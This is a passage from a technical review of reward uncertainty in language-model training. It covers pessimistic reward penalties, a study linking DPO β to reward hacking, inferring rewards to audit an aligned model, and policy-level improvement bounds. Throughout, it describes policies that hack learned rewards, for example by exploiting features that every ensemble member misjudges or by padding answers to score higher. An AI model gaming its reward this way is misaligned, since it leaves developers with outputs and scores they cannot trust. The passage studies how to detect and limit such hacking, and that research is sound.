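SignCert-PO, the researchers' own method, samples a group of answers to each prompt and starts from each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward of the whole group. If the advantage is positive, the method subtracts

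ε‖z − z̄‖,

where z̄ is the average feature vector of the group. If the advantage is negative, it adds the same amount. This is equivalent to moving the advantage by ε standard deviations under a distribution in which every weight is equally uncertain. The method therefore ignores which weights the preferences have determined, yet it beat AdvPO in all six tests. One possible reason is that it measures uncertainty about the difference between answers to the same prompt, which is what determines the policy's update.

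These results are limited as evidence of how the methods would work in practice. Ono and colleagues chose each method's settings using scores from the gold model, which a real developer would not have. Some scores come from a single training run, including the ensemble penalty's scores in four of the six tests. Being cautious about the reward also did not remove the need to penalize the policy for moving away from the reference model. When the researchers cut that penalty to a tenth of its usual value, the gold reward collapsed with SignCert-PO too.

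An ensemble penalty also can't help when all the members make the same mistake, as nearly all the sampled rewards did in Seaquest. According to Ono and colleagues' summary, Eisenstein and colleagues reported in 2024 that policies still exploited misleading features if every reward model in the ensemble agreed on them.

### Staying close to the reference model

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that conservative training can make reward hacking worse. They varied the DPO parameter β, which controls how closely the language model stays to its reference model during the first stage of training, but did not test a penalty for uncertainty.

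A 14-billion-parameter model was trained at three values of β. Each version was then trained further on GSM8K questions, using the average score of three smaller reward models. Hacking was measured by the gap between the learned reward and the true accuracy, each divided by its starting value. This gap was summed over the periods of training when it was positive. The totals were 31.1 for β = 0.31, 43.0 for β = 1 and 145.8 for β = 2.38.

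The evidence for a general effect is weak. Three random numbers come out in increasing order one time in six, so a perfect rank correlation across three values means little. The second-stage penalty also grew stronger as β increased, so the result cannot be attributed to the first stage alone.

The measure is also doubtful. The gap was negative for most of training, which by the paper's definition means that accuracy had usually grown more than the learned reward, relative to their starting values. At the lowest β, the gap fell to about −3 million, probably because the calculation divides by a starting accuracy of zero plus a tiny constant.

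The proposed explanation is that a high β reduces the variety of the model's answers, which helps the second stage find errors in the reward. But the measured variety was almost the same at all three values, and the proof in the appendix shows variety increasing with β, the opposite of the proposition it is meant to support. Sahoo and colleagues' concern is still reasonable, because the three reward models disagreed slightly more about the answers of models trained with a higher β. A developer would need to measure closeness to a reference model and certainty about the reward separately.

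### Inferring a reward from a model's answers

A posterior can also describe what a finished language model appears to have learned. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) infer a reward by comparing a model's answers before and after alignment training. In their main test, a toxicity classifier supplied the true reward for that training, so they could check the inferred reward against it. They also tested the method on helpfulness.

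The audit has three stages:

1. **Infer the reward.** For each prompt, take one answer from the original model and one from the aligned model, and treat the second as preferred. Fit a Gaussian distribution over linear reward weights with variational inference, using the Bradley-Terry likelihood. Repeat this with new batches of data, each time using the last posterior as the next prior.
2. **Examine the uncertainty.** Separate the uncertainty about the reward weights from the randomness of the preferences. Then check whether uncertainty about the weights rises for unfamiliar prompts or after irrelevant keywords are added.
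3. **Train on the result.** Use the mean reward to train the original model again. Compare its reward, its distance from the original model and its toxicity with those from training on the true reward.

There is a good mathematical reason to use the Bradley-Terry model here, even though nobody has judged the answers. Suppose alignment training found the best policy for a reward R with reference penalty β. Then π_aligned is proportional to π_original exp(R/β). Given two answers a and b to the same prompt, one from each model, Bayes' rule gives

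P(a came from the aligned model) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(a) − R(b))/β)).

This is the Bradley-Terry formula, where 1/β is the reliability of the preferences. An auditor who doesn't know β can't recover the scale of the reward. Real training also won't find the best policy exactly.

Bou and colleagues report that training on the inferred reward reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true one, and that the uncertainty identified unfamiliar prompts. The first result shows that the mean reward is useful for training, but not that the method found the model's actual objective, because different rewards can lead to the same behaviour.

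Changes in the posterior's width are also a much weaker diagnostic than they seem. The researchers take steady shrinkage as evidence that the reward is becoming less ambiguous, and expansion as a warning of conflicting data or a wrong model. But the posterior would contract even if the labels were random, because every comparison adds zero or positive curvature, whichever answer it favours. At the exact optimum of their variational objective, each weight's variance can therefore only shrink or stay the same from one batch to the next.

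A real audit would be harder in two other ways. The first stage needs answers from the unaligned version of the model, which outsiders often can't obtain. The third stage compares the result with training on the true reward, which an auditor wouldn't have, since the purpose of the audit is to infer it.

### From single answers to a whole policy

The cautious reward and the intervals in *RewardUQ* describe one answer at a time. Someone deciding whether to release a language model needs to know how good its answers are on average, as in the bounds that Brown and colleagues computed for Atari policies. The last-layer posterior can supply such a bound. If Φ is the average feature vector of the policy's answers over a set of prompts, and Φ_ref is the same average for the reference model, then the 5th percentile of the improvement in expected reward is

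θ_MAP · (Φ − Φ_ref) − 1.645 √((Φ − Φ_ref)ᵀH⁻¹(Φ − Φ_ref)).

Subtracting the reference model's average reward on the same prompts removes any part of the reward that depends only on the prompt. This helps because the comparisons always involve two answers to the same prompt, so they contain no information about that part.

This bound depends on whether errors are shared across answers, so the variances of single answers are not enough to compute it. Suppose a policy writes 1,000 answers, and the reward estimate for each has a standard deviation of 1. The average reward then has a standard deviation of about 0.03 if the errors are independent, but 1 if every answer relies on the same overrated feature. Reward hacking tends to produce shared errors, because a policy that has found a trick uses it repeatedly.

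Errors in the posterior carry over to the bound. In the invented example with length and sources, suppose the reference model writes 100 words and the new policy pads every answer to 300. The expected improvement is 1.89 with a standard deviation of 0.43, so the 5th percentile is about 1.18. Judged by this bound, the padded answers would be clearly better, even if people had preferred the longer answers in the data for the information in them.

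None of these studies reports how often such a bound holds for a whole policy. *RewardUQ* tests calibration on pairs of answers and does not train a policy. Yu et al. and Ono et al. measure whether caution leads to better answers, and the policy-level checks in *The Alignment Auditor* compare training runs.

Researchers could use a gold model to run the missing coverage test. They would generate many sets of preferences from its scores, fit a posterior to each set, and compute bounds for the same group of policies, including some known reward hacks. Coverage would be the share of bounds that lie below the policy's actual improvement, as scored by the gold model. To put the bounds and the actual improvement in the same units, the researchers would have to draw the preferences from the Bradley-Terry model. Good coverage would therefore not guarantee good coverage with human judgements, which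 may not follow that model.
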